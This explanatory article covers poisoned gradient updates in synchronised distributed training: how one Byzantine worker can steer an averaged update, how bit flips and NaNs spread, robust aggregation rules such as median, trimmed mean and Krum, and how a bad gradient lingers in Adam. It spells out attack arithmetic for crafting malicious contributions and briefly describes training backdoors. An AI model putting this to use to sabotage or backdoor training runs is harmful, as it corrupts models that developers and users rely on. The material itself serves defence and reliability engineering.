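# Poisoned updates in synchronised distributed training: divergence, failure to converge and collapse

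## What happens in a synchronised training step, and what is a poisoned update?

A neural network, such as a large language model, consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. There are often billions of them. At each step, a program runs the model on some examples, calculates a single number called the loss that measures how wrong its predictions were, and changes every weight slightly to lower the loss. Training a large model this way takes far too long on one machine, so developers spread the work over many. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software from the Allen Institute for AI that handles a model of 1.2 trillion weights on 512 graphics processors (GPUs).

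In synchronised training, a worker is a machine, or group of machines, that computes a contribution to a shared update. The workers hold identical weights, combine their contributions and apply the same update before any of them starts the next step. An error in one worker's contribution therefore enters the update that every worker applies. A poisoned update is a contribution that differs, whatever the cause, from what honest, correct computation on proper data would have produced. A corrupted interval is a run of consecutive steps that each contain at least one poisoned update.

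### One step, from batch to new weights

The simplest arrangement is data parallelism, in which every worker keeps a full copy of the model and reads different examples. The examples used for one update form a batch. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes eight GPUs that each process 65,536 tokens (word fragments), for a batch of 524,288 tokens. The steps below follow the order in PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026), a design note for a widely used training library, with clipping added where it usually occurs in training code.

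1. All workers start from the same weights. When the run begins, one worker broadcasts its weights to the others.
2. Each worker runs its own share of the batch through the model and computes the loss (the forward pass).
3. Each worker then goes backwards through the model to find its local gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight moved (the backward pass).
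4. The workers average their gradients through an operation known as all-reduce, and each of them gets the same average back.
5. If the averaged gradient is too long, the training code scales it down. This is gradient clipping.
6. On each worker an optimiser turns the gradient into a change of the weights. Since the starting weights and the gradient were the same everywhere, so are the new weights.

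Leaving out the clipping, and with the simplest optimiser, the whole step fits on one line. In the form that Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, give it, with $N$ workers,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\gamma_t}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_{k,t}$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_{k,t}$ for the gradient from worker $k$, and $\gamma_t$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), "stochastic" because each batch is a random sample of the data. Take four workers and a single weight that stands at 1.00. If the local gradients are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the average is 0.2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 0.98 on all four.

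A single machine that processed the entire batch would arrive at the same result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *PyTorch Distributed*, made this equivalence a design requirement. They describe all-reduce as an operation that takes an array from every worker and returns one result to all of them. The arrays must be the same size, but the operation places no condition on their values. The optimiser has no further information about the individual contributions, because it receives only the averaged gradient, as it would when training on a single machine. The function that combines the contributions into one update is called the aggregation rule, and it is usually a plain average.

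Clipping does act on the numbers, though only on their overall size. With a limit $\tau$ on the gradient's norm (its length as a vector), the clipped gradient is

$$\tilde g = g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) sets the clipping threshold $\tau$ to 1, as is common. Clipping shortens a gradient longer than $\tau$ without changing its direction, so if a bad contribution has turned the average the wrong way, the clipped gradient still points the wrong way.

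Most language-model runs use Adam or one of its variants instead of plain SGD. *Adam* (2014) introduced an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. These averages make up the optimiser state, and they let past gradients influence later steps. The workers periodically save the weights and the optimiser state to disk as a checkpoint, so the run can resume after a crash.

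Large runs often divide the storage differently. In the Olmo-core software, for instance, each worker can keep and update only a slice of the optimiser state and the high-precision weights. The workers then rebuild the full set, so every copy of the model still ends the step with the same weights.

### With and without synchronisation

In asynchronous training, workers do not wait for one another. Each worker fetches the current weights from a central parameter server, computes a gradient, sends it back and starts again. By the time the gradient arrives, other workers have changed the weights, so the gradient is out of date. Chen and colleagues measured this staleness in an image classifier trained by 40 workers. On average, gradients were about 14.5 updates out of date in the top layer and 39 in the bottom layer. They also simulated staleness in a small digit recogniser, where the best test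 error rose from 0.36% to 0.79% once gradients were 50 steps old. Synchronised training removes the problem because every gradient is computed from the weights it will update.

In synchronised training, each step waits for the slowest worker. To reduce this wait, Chen and colleagues added a few backup workers, so the update uses the first $N$ gradients to arrive and drops the rest. Because this rule selects gradients only by arrival time, a wrong gradient among the first $N$ still counts in full.

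Synchronisation also removes a small accidental protection. In an asynchronous run, a bad gradient changes the weights on the server, but workers that fetched their weights earlier still hold an undamaged version until their next fetch. After a synchronised step, every worker holds the same wrong weights, so the copies cannot serve as backups for one another and comparing them does not reveal the error. (Comparison does help when a fault occurs after the averaging, inside one worker's own optimiser step, because that worker's copy then differs from the rest.) The only clean copy is on disk, in a checkpoint from before the corrupted interval.

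If a model is too big for one worker, engineers can instead split its layers into stages and give each worker one stage. Intermediate results then pass from worker to worker in the forward pass, and their gradients pass back. An error in one stage can therefore reach the others within a single step, before any averaging.

Where connections are slow, workers can instead take many steps alone between synchronisations. They then either average their weights or send a pseudo-gradient, which is the total change each worker has made to its weights since the last synchronisation. *Agora* (2026), a system for training over the internet, combines this with stages, so that workers holding the same stage average their weights only periodically.

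### Where poisoned updates come from

Malicious participants matter most in runs that anyone can join. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 communication rounds, and anyone could register and submit updates for payment. Their system scores the submissions, but they concede that a single oversized update could disrupt the aggregate if it were included before the scores reflected the sender's behaviour. They also expect bad contributions from people who mean no harm but are trying out ways to earn more.

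Corrupted data, such as garbled text or wrong labels, produces a poisoned update without any error in the computation. The worker correctly computes the gradient for those examples, but that gradient is wrong for the task. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists biased samples among the causes of Byzantine behaviour, in which a worker may send any value at all, through malice or fault.

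The effect of bad data depends on whether it sits with a few workers or in a pool that all of them draw from. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, separates the two settings. If fewer than half of the machines are bad, more samples keep reducing the error on convex problems (bowl-shaped ones, simpler than neural networks). If an adversary can corrupt some of every machine's data, no algorithm can reduce the error below a certain level, however many samples it takes.

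Faulty hardware can also poison an update. Silent data corruption is a wrong result that the system doesn't flag, and Google's Gemini team estimated that it affected their training every week or two. Error-correcting memory protects stored bits, but as Altenbernd and colleagues point out, it cannot detect mistakes in arithmetic. A chip stores a number as a sign, a fraction and an exponent, and errors in the exponent are usually the most dangerous. According to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), flipping exponent bit $j$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by $2^{2^j}$, provided the result is still finite. For $j = 4$, that factor is 65,536. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped each bit position in turn, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on training.

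### The same error from different causes

Suppose worker $j$ should have sent $g_j$ and sent $g_j + e$. Writing $\bar g$ for the correct average, the workers now compute

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k + e\right) = \bar g + \frac{e}{N}$$

and under plain SGD every copy of the model lands $\gamma e/N$ away from where it should be. In the example with four workers, let the last one send 8.2 where it should have sent 0.2. Then $e$ is 8, the average is 2.2, and the weight goes to 0.78 instead of 0.98, on all four machines. The cause of $e$ appears nowhere in the formula. If an attacker, a bad file and a broken chip each produced the same $e$ at the same step, the weights afterwards would be the same too. (Altenbernd and colleagues ran their own experiments on a single GPU. For the claim that one corrupted gradient contaminates every worker they cite ByteDance, but it follows from the averaging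 anyway.)

The causes differ in which errors they can produce and when. A faulty chip produces errors without regard to what would hurt the model most. In their experiments, Xia and colleagues therefore flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 randomly chosen values, in 1% of the steps. Bad data can only produce gradients that some set of examples would give, although whoever writes the examples may choose them carefully. The Byzantine workers studied in theory don't have this limit. Blanchard and colleagues assume that such a worker has access to the aggregation rule and everything the honest workers have sent, which is enough to determine the result under plain averaging. Alistarh and colleagues also allow bad machines to collude and adapt to all earlier gradients.

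A proof that training survives a given number of Byzantine workers also applies to the same number of broken chips, as long as its other assumptions hold. One common assumption, that the honest workers all draw clean, independent samples, fails when the shared data is bad. The reverse inference is much riskier, because the fact that a model tolerates random bit flips is weak evidence that it would withstand an opponent who can wait for a vulnerable moment or keep each error just small enough to pass a filter.

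### Four outcomes, and one that is outside the subject

The table gives an invented loss curve for each outcome, for a language model whose corruption begins at step 1,000. For comparison, a model that assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,000.

| Training loss at step | 999 | 1,001 | 1,050 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
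| Clean run | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Spike that fades | 4.3 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Divergence | 4.3 | 9.0 | 400 | undefined | undefined |
| Failure to converge | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Training collapse | 4.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss. If it fades, the loss curve rejoins that of the clean run. Altenbernd and colleagues occasionally saw small spikes when they injected faults into the forward pass, and the loss returned immediately to its earlier level. Divergence means that the loss or the weights grow without bound, or become infinite or undefined. In their experiments, flips in several of the higher exponent bits caused divergence.

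When training fails to converge, the loss stops falling or settles clearly above the level that clean training reaches. When the same researchers injected a fault at every step, their smallest model had a loss of 7.38 after 1,000 steps, compared with 4.30 for clean runs.

In training collapse, the model loses most of what it had learned, and further training does not restore it in useful time. For the first few steps, a collapse can look just like a tall spike. A curve of that shape also does not prove that the run was poisoned. In the staleness experiments of Chen and colleagues, the digit recogniser's error sometimes jumped to 90%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits, although the only fault was old gradients.

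Deciding what counts as "clearly above" takes a yardstick. Xia and colleagues compare each faulty run with a clean one and record two gaps in the loss, the largest at any step and the one at the end:

$$D_{\text{max}} = \max_t\big(L_{\text{fault}}(t) - L_{\text{clean}}(t)\big), \qquad D_{\text{final}} = L_{\text{fault}}(T) - L_{\text{clean}}(T)$$

They divide each gap by the largest such difference they found between repeated clean runs, which for one model of 135 million weights was less than 0.0005 at the final step. The two measures ranked the faults differently. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights between tokens, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest gaps at the end. Several other kinds of fault caused high peaks that mostly faded, so the height of a peak is a poor guide to the lasting damage. However, the runs with that model continued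 for only about 800 steps after the first possible fault, so damage that takes longer to fade would count as lasting.

A backdoor would not show up in the table. An attacker who plants one alters the training so that the model misbehaves on inputs with a secret trigger and performs normally on everything else, so the loss curve stays close to that of the clean run. The four outcomes above all damage ordinary performance, so backdoors are a separate subject.

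## Why can one worker's contribution change the whole average?

A plain average over $N$ workers multiplies each contribution by $1/N$ but places no limit on its size, so one worker can shift the average by any amount. Blanchard and colleagues stated this as a lemma covering every aggregation rule that multiplies the contributions by fixed coefficients and adds them up.

### The lemma and its proof

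Let the rule be

$$F(g_1,\dots,g_N)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k g_k$$

with no coefficient $\lambda_k$ equal to zero. In the plain average, every $\lambda_k$ is $1/N$. Then for any vector $u$, a single Byzantine worker can make the result exactly $u$.

To prove it, suppose the Byzantine worker is number $N$ and let it send

$$g_N=\frac{1}{\lambda_N}\left(u-\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\lambda_k g_k\right)$$

Multiplying by $\lambda_N$ gives $u$ minus everything the other workers contribute to the sum. Adding their part back leaves $u$.

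Under plain SGD without clipping, the attacker can choose the next weights. It picks any weights $\theta^*$, which could be random numbers, and aims for $u=(\theta_t-\theta^*)/\gamma_t$. This moves every copy of the model from $\theta_t$ to $\theta^*$ in one step.

Giving the suspect worker a smaller coefficient doesn't help, because the worker can send a proportionally larger vector. A coefficient of zero would help, but as Blanchard and colleagues note, the server would first have to identify the Byzantine worker.

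Now take ten workers and a single weight. Nine workers send +1, and the tenth wants the average to be −5. By the formula it should send $10\times(-5)-9=-59$, and indeed

$$\frac{9\times 1-59}{10}=-5$$

If 999 workers send +1 and one sends −1,999, the average is −1, since $(999-1{,}999)/1{,}000=-1$. In general, if all the honest workers send $g$, one attacker among $N$ workers can make the average $u$ by sending $g+N(u-g)$. The required deviation from $g$ grows only in proportion to the number of workers. The 16-bit number format bfloat16, common in language-model training, goes up to about $3\times10^{38}$, so its range doesn't limit the attacker.

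Adding workers makes an average more accurate when their errors are random and limited in size, because the errors partly cancel. It doesn't protect the average against an error of unlimited size, and it makes such an error more likely. If each worker independently has a 0.1% chance of going badly wrong in a given period, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with ten workers and 63% with 1,000.

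### What an attacker can do with less

The proof assumes that the worker can send values of any size and knows what all the others are sending. The second assumption is needed only to make the average exactly $u$. If the worker ignores the others and sends $Nu$, the average is $u$ plus the others' sum divided by $N$, so it differs from $u$ by roughly one ordinary gradient. In the ten-worker example, the worker would send −50 and the average would be −4.1 instead of −5.

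A worker can also guess what the others send by computing an honest gradient of its own. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, point out that an attacker needs only an estimate of the gradient to attack an average, and that getting one takes about as much computation as a normal training step. In the example, the tenth worker would compute +1, assume that the others had the same result, and arrive at −59.

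A random hardware fault can do damage too. Suppose ten workers each compute 0.00001 for some weight, and a bit flip on one of them multiplies its value by 65,536. The average is then about 6,500 times too large. If the flip had shrunk the value to almost nothing, the average would be only 10% too small. Xia and colleagues use this asymmetry to defend against bit flips. They multiply the loss by a power of two before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient until the exponent bits they want to protect are 1. A flip in one of those bits then shrinks the value. They divide the gradients by the same power of two just before clipping, so correct updates don't change.

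Lost data can have a similar effect to a bit flip. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues write in *AGGREGATHOR* that missing or shuffled coordinates in even one gradient can make training diverge when gradients are averaged.

The values needn't be extreme either. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 workers and gave two of them (5%) wrong labels, replacing each digit $y$ with $9-y$. Those two workers sent only values of moderate size and had no information about the other 38. With plain averaging, test accuracy still fell from 88.0% to 76.8%.

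### Infinite and undefined values

Computer arithmetic has a value for infinity, which stands for results too large to store, and a value called NaN ("not a number") for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity. Infinity plus any finite number is infinity, and any sum that includes a NaN is NaN. If one of ten workers contributes a NaN, the sum is therefore NaN, and so is the average. All-reduce then returns the NaN to every worker.

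In *A Distributed View from a Single GPU*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) put a NaN into one element of one worker's gradient. Another worker received it through all-reduce, and one of that worker's weights became NaN.

Clipping the average can spread the damage from one bad element to the rest of the gradient within the same step. The norm of a vector that contains a NaN is NaN, so the clipping factor is also NaN, and multiplying by it makes every element NaN. If the bad element is infinite, the factor is $\tau/\infty=0$. This sets all the finite elements to zero and turns the infinite one into NaN, because zero times infinity is undefined. Training code can avoid both outcomes by checking for NaN and infinite values before clipping and skipping the step if it finds any.

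A NaN is easy to notice, but the combined gradient doesn't show which machine it came from. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how engineers look for the source. If standard tests of the GPUs and the network find nothing, each machine runs one training step on a reference model with preset weights and a fixed input. The engineers compare the outputs bit by bit and remove any machine whose output is wrong.

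### Limiting each contribution, or only the average

The lemma depends on unlimited values, so an obvious remedy is to limit them. It matters a great deal where the limit goes.

Suppose the server clips each contribution to a size of at most 1 before averaging. The nine honest values stay at +1, the −59 becomes −1, and the average is

$$\frac{9-1}{10}=0.8$$

The step is slightly too short but still goes in the right direction. If no contribution can be longer than $\tau$, replacing one of them changes the average by at most $2\tau/N$. One worker's influence is then on the order of $1/N$, so it shrinks as workers are added. With 1,000 workers, the same attack gives an average of 0.998.

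If the limit applies only to the average, as in ordinary gradient clipping, it shortens the average without changing its direction. The average of −5 becomes −1, and the attacker can repeat the attack at every step. In a model with many weights, the attacker's vector can be so much longer than the others that it determines the direction of the average almost alone.

Clipping the average also throws away the honest work. In the fault-injection experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues, the gradient norm was normally about 2, but faults in the backward pass pushed it as high as $10^{19}$. If an average of that length has to shrink to 1, the honest part shrinks by the same factor and practically vanishes. Altenbernd and colleagues expect the same in distributed training, where one worker's extreme gradient would waste everyone's work for the step. (What the optimiser does with a clipped gradient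 is a separate matter, which belongs to the later steps.)

Limiting each contribution is harder. A malicious worker can leave the clipping out of its own code, so the receiver has to apply it. The receiver needs the separate contributions to do this, but all-reduce returns only their combination. Clipping by each worker can be enough to protect against faulty chips, provided the fault occurs before the clipping. Some training runs open to the public use a related measure and normalise each contribution to a standard size.

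The example also makes this kind of limit look more effective than it would be with real gradients, because its honest workers all agree, whereas real gradients come from different examples and are noisy. Suppose five of the nine honest workers send +1 and four send −1. Their sum is +1, so a tenth worker sending −1 brings the total to zero. The limit holds the attacker to a tenth of the total magnitude, but that is enough to cancel the honest workers' sum, which is the same size.

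A limit can be more effective when it is measured from a point near the honest average instead of from zero. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) analyses a rule called centred clipping. The server starts from a reference vector $v$ that should already be close to the honest average, clips each contribution's difference from $v$, averages the clipped differences and adds the result to $v$. With $v=1$ and a limit of 0.5, the attack in the ten-worker example gives 0.95. The proof requires $v$ to be reasonably accurate and independent of the honest samples. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) instead clips the change in each worker's gradient from one step to the next, which should be small when the weights have barely moved.

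### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Another way around the lemma is to choose which contributions count based on their values, because the lemma applies only when the coefficients are fixed. Three such rules recur in the literature.

The **coordinate-wise median** treats each weight of the model separately. The server sorts the values it received for that weight and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if there is an even number of values. In the example, the sorted list is −59 followed by nine values of +1. The fifth and sixth values are both +1, so the median is +1, and it would still be +1 if the attacker had sent minus one billion.

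The **trimmed mean** also treats each weight separately. The server sorts the values, removes the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of them, where $\beta$ is below one half, and averages the rest. With ten workers and $\beta=0.1$, it removes the −59 and one of the +1s, and the other eight average +1. The engineer has to choose $\beta$ at least as large as the fraction of bad workers. If two workers send −59 and $\beta$ is still 0.1, one bad value remains and the result is $(7-59)/8=-6.5$.

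**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole vectors. For an assumed number $f$ of Byzantine workers, it works as follows.

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of contributions.
2. For each contribution, add up the squared distances to its $N-f-2$ nearest neighbours. The total is its score.
3. Use the contribution with the lowest score as the update, and ignore all the others.

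With ten workers and $f=1$, Krum scores each contribution by summing the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours. An honest +1 has at least seven identical neighbours, so its score is 0. The −59 is 60 away from all the others, so its score is $7\times 60^2=25{,}200$. Krum returns the contribution with the lowest score, which is +1.

Krum fails without the restriction to near neighbours. Suppose the server instead picked the contribution with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, and two of the ten workers were attackers. The eight honest workers send +1, one attacker sends −53, and the other sends −5, which is the average of all ten values. The total is 2,592 for the −5 and 2,952 for each +1, so the server would choose −5. Krum with $f=2$ counts only the six nearest neighbours, so the −5 scores 216, each +1 scores 0, and the server chooses +1.

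### How many bad workers each rule tolerates

No rule can cope when half the workers are bad. If five workers send 0 and five send 1, nothing in the numbers shows which group is honest. Below one half, the question is how far a rule's output can end up from the honest average. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure this with a coefficient

$$\kappa^\star=\sup\frac{\lVert F-\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2}$$

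where $S$ is the group of $N-f$ honest workers, $x_i$ are their contributions and $\bar x_S$ is their average. The coefficient is the largest possible squared error of the rule, relative to how much the honest workers disagree among themselves. For the plain average it is infinite. It can be finite only if $N>2f$, and no rule gets it below $f/(N-2f)$.

With one bad worker out of ten, that floor is 0.125. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves an upper bound of $4\left(1+\frac{f}{N-2f}\right)^2$ for the coordinate-wise median, which is about 5.1 in this case. Krum's coefficient lies between 0.8 and about 6.6, by the bounds of Bareilles and colleagues. With four bad workers out of ten, the floor rises to 2 and the median's upper bound to 36, so the guarantee gets much weaker well before it disappears.

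| Rule | Result in the example | Bad workers tolerated, out of ten | Computation | Values used for each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −5 | 0 | grows with $N$ | all ten |
| Coordinate-wise median | +1 | 4 | grows with $N$ | the middle two |
| Trimmed mean | +1 | 4, if $\beta=0.4$ | slightly more than the median | two, if $\beta=0.4$ |
| Krum | +1 | 3 | grows with $N^2$ | one |

These numbers depend on assumptions that are hard to meet for large neural networks. For the median, Yin and colleagues assume that gradients have limited variance and skewness. Their theorem also requires the share of bad workers, plus a term that grows like $\sqrt{d/N}$ for a model with $d$ weights and $N$ workers, to stay below one half. A model with a billion weights would need more than four billion workers. The bound in *Fixing by Mixing* has no such condition, but it scales with the honest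 workers' disagreement, which can be very large when summed over a billion weights.

For the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues assume that extreme gradient values are rarer still, with probabilities that fall at least exponentially. The number of weights appears in the error bound instead of in a condition on the number of workers. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that if the gradients are known only to have limited variance, both coordinate-wise rules can have errors $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable. With a billion weights, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 32,000.

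Krum requires $2f+2<N$, so it tolerates three bad workers out of ten but not four. It also needs the honest workers' gradients to be close to the true gradient. For ten workers and one attacker, the condition of Blanchard and colleagues requires a typical error below about 21% of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce this error, but the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a flat region of the loss, so the condition eventually fails. Their proof therefore shows only that the model reaches the edge of such a region, where attackers can start to exploit the noise.

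The share of faulty workers a method can tolerate also depends on how robustness is defined. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which Krum is guaranteed to tolerate only up to a quarter of the workers being faulty, and only if the server first divides the contributions into small groups and averages each group. With the same grouping and averaging, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all contributions) is guaranteed to tolerate up to half.

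Krum is also weak when errors hit individual coordinates instead of whole workers. Suppose each of ten workers sends a vector with one wrong number, each in a different place. Any vector that Krum selects contains an error, but the coordinate-wise median is taken over nine correct values and one wrong one at each affected place. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that neither averaging nor Krum is resilient to this kind of corruption. Scattered bit flips and damaged network packets may well resemble it.

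### What the robust rules cost

On the digit task with two mislabelled workers, the median reached 87.2% accuracy and the trimmed mean 86.9%, compared with 88.0% for averaging without bad workers. These drops in accuracy are small, but the honest workers in that test held random samples of the same data. When honest workers' data differ, a robust rule can discard useful information along with the attacks. If six honest workers send 0 and four send 1, the average is 0.4 and the median is 0, so the four workers have no effect on the update. *Learning from History* reports that the median and Krum can fail in this way even with no bad workers, on a version of the digit data in which some digits are much rarer than others.

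Krum discards the most, because it keeps only one gradient out of $N$. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that, when no worker is bad, it may need up to $N$ times as many steps as averaging, which would cancel the benefit of using many workers. The usual remedy is Multi-Krum, which averages the $m$ contributions with the lowest scores. For ten workers, one of them bad, and $m=9$, the bounds of Bareilles and colleagues put Multi-Krum's coefficient between 0.5 and about 2.6, which is better than the guarantee for Krum. They call theirs the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Damaskinos and colleagues had published a proof in 2019, but it showed a weaker property, that training converges to some flat region of the loss, possibly one where the model performs poorly.

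*Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) notes that Krum's pairwise distances take a lot of computation when there are many workers. With 1,000 workers there are about 500,000 pairs, and each distance calculation includes every weight in the model. The receiver also has to collect each worker's gradient separately. For a model of a billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, this means 2 gigabytes from each worker at every step, or 2 terabytes from 1,000 workers.

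Damaskinos and colleagues measured the overhead of two such rules in a working system with no attackers. Compared with ordinary TensorFlow, a widely used training library, Multi-Krum added 19% overhead. Bulyan, a stricter rule that combines Krum's selection with a coordinate-wise median and requires $N\ge 4f+3$, added 43%. They also had to make both rules handle infinite and NaN coordinates, since a single NaN can corrupt a sort or distance calculation just as it corrupts a sum.

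## How can one bad update keep doing damage in later steps?

A poisoned update changes the weights and the optimiser state, which later steps start from. Even if the next batch is clean, the workers compute its gradient at the wrong weights, and an optimiser such as Adam combines that gradient with averages that still contain the bad value.

### Where the bad step leaves the weights

Take a single weight $\theta$ with the quadratic loss $L=\tfrac{h}{2}\theta^2$. The number $h$ is the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weight moves. Plain SGD with learning rate $\eta$ gives

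$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta h\,\theta_t=(1-\eta h)\,\theta_t$$

If $\eta h$ lies between 0 and 2, the factor $1-\eta h$ lies between −1 and 1, and every step brings the weight closer to the minimum at zero, wherever it starts. With $\eta h=0.1$, a weight moved to 1,000 times its usual distance from the minimum returns to its usual distance after 66 steps, and a weight moved to a million times that distance takes twice as long. A single finite displacement therefore can't cause lasting divergence on a quadratic loss when $\eta h$ is in this range.

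A bad update can still waste a lot of time. In a direction with little curvature, say $\eta h=0.002$, the same thousandfold displacement takes about 3,450 steps to undo. If the run ends before then, it fails to converge.

Lasting divergence requires the curvature to be higher away from the path of training. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* that a gradient-descent step lowers the loss as long as the curvature stays below $2/\eta$ everywhere between the old weights and the new ones, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss can therefore keep rising only if the steps cross regions where the curvature is at least $2/\eta$. One bad step can move the weights into such a region even if clean training would never go near it.

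The loss $\theta^4/4$ is a simple example. Its gradient is $\theta^3$ and its curvature is $3\theta^2$, so it gets steeper with distance. With a learning rate of 0.1,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-0.1\,\theta_t^3=\theta_t\,(1-0.1\,\theta_t^2)$$

Suppose ten workers train this weight and its current value is 1, so the honest gradient is also 1. If one worker sends −309, the average is −30 and the weight jumps to 4. If it sends −409, the average is −40 and the weight jumps to 5. In both cases, all ten workers send honest gradients from then on.

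| Honest steps after the bad one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown to 4 | 4 | −2.4 | −1.02 | −0.91 |
| Thrown to 5 | 5 | −7.5 | 34.7 | −4,139 |
| Thrown to 5, later gradients clipped to 1 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

If the bad update moves the weight to 4, honest steps bring it back towards the minimum. From 5, each honest step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the weight passes $10^{28}$ in size after five steps and overflows on the sixth. The threshold is about 4.47, where $0.1\,\theta^2=2$.

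The curvature at the landing point doesn't by itself determine whether the run diverges. At $\theta=4$ the curvature is 48, more than double the limit of $2/\eta=20$, but the first step back lands where the curvature is lower. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found something comparable in a small transformer (the type of network behind language models). Several curvatures were 5% to 14% above $2/\eta$, while the curvature along the actual step equalled $2/\eta$, so exceeding the limit in some direction didn't mean the run was diverging.

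Clipping the later gradients prevents divergence in the second case. At $\theta=5$ the gradient is 125. Clipped to 1, it moves the weight by 0.1 per step, so the weight is back at 1 after forty steps. This works because the honest gradient points in the right direction and only its size causes the divergence. Clipping would also have weakened the original attack by reducing the average of −40 to −1, which moves the weight only to 1.1. The attacker would have to poison forty steps in a row to move the weight to 5.

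Real networks differ from the example in ways that can make recovery harder. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) analyses Adam on the same family of losses, $|x|^n$ with $n>2$, and describes how the flat region around the minimum shrinks during training. A run that can recover from a displacement early in training could therefore fail to recover from the same displacement later. The loss of a neural network also has many minima, whereas $\theta^4/4$ has only one. A displaced model can settle in a worse minimum without diverging, and clipping will not bring it back.

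### What the bad gradient leaves in Adam's averages

Plain SGD uses each gradient once. Adam uses it again at every later step, through the two running averages that it keeps for each weight:

$$m_t=(1-\beta_1)\,g_t+\beta_1\,m_{t-1}$$

$$v_t=(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2+\beta_2\,v_{t-1}$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

The first average, $m$, is the momentum, which sets the direction. Dividing by the root of the second average, $v$, makes the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The full algorithm also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in a run. $\beta_1$ is usually 0.9. The default for $\beta_2$ is 0.999, but Bai and colleagues note that many recent language-model runs use 0.95 or less.

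If a weight's gradient stays at a constant $g$, then $m$ settles at $g$ and $v$ at $g^2$, so the weight moves by the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. The learning rate is therefore a natural unit for measuring damage.

Now let one unclipped gradient have a value $S>0$ so large that it dominates both averages for a while. After $k$ more steps,

$$m_k\approx(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^k\,S,\qquad v_k\approx(1-\beta_2)\,\beta_2^k\,S^2$$

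The movement at that step is the learning rate times $m_k/\sqrt{v_k}$:

$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^k$$

$S$ has cancelled. A gradient a million times too large moves the weight no further than one that is only a thousand times too large. The movements form a geometric series, and their sum is

$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\beta_1/\sqrt{\beta_2}}$$

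With $\beta_2=0.999$ this is $3.16\times10.05$, or about 32 learning rates. With $\beta_2=0.95$ it is $0.447\times13.05$, or about 6. About a tenth of the movement or less happens in the poisoned step. The rest happens in later steps, even though every worker is then sending honest gradients, because those gradients are at first negligible compared with what the spike left in $m$.

After roughly 44 steps, a spike of 1,000 times the usual size has faded from the first average. The second average takes much longer to recover, and until it does, the weight barely moves. Choose units in which the usual squared gradient is 1, so that $v$ is normally about 1. The spike's share of $v$ shrinks back to that level when

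$$(1-\beta_2)\,\beta_2^k\,S^2=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k=\frac{\ln\!\big((1-\beta_2)\,S^2\big)}{-\ln\beta_2}$$

For $S=1{,}000$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, $k$ is $\ln(1{,}000)/0.0010$, or about 6,900 steps. For $\beta_2=0.95$ it is $\ln(50{,}000)/0.0513$, or about 210.

| One gradient 1,000 times the usual size | $\beta_2=0.999$ | $\beta_2=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
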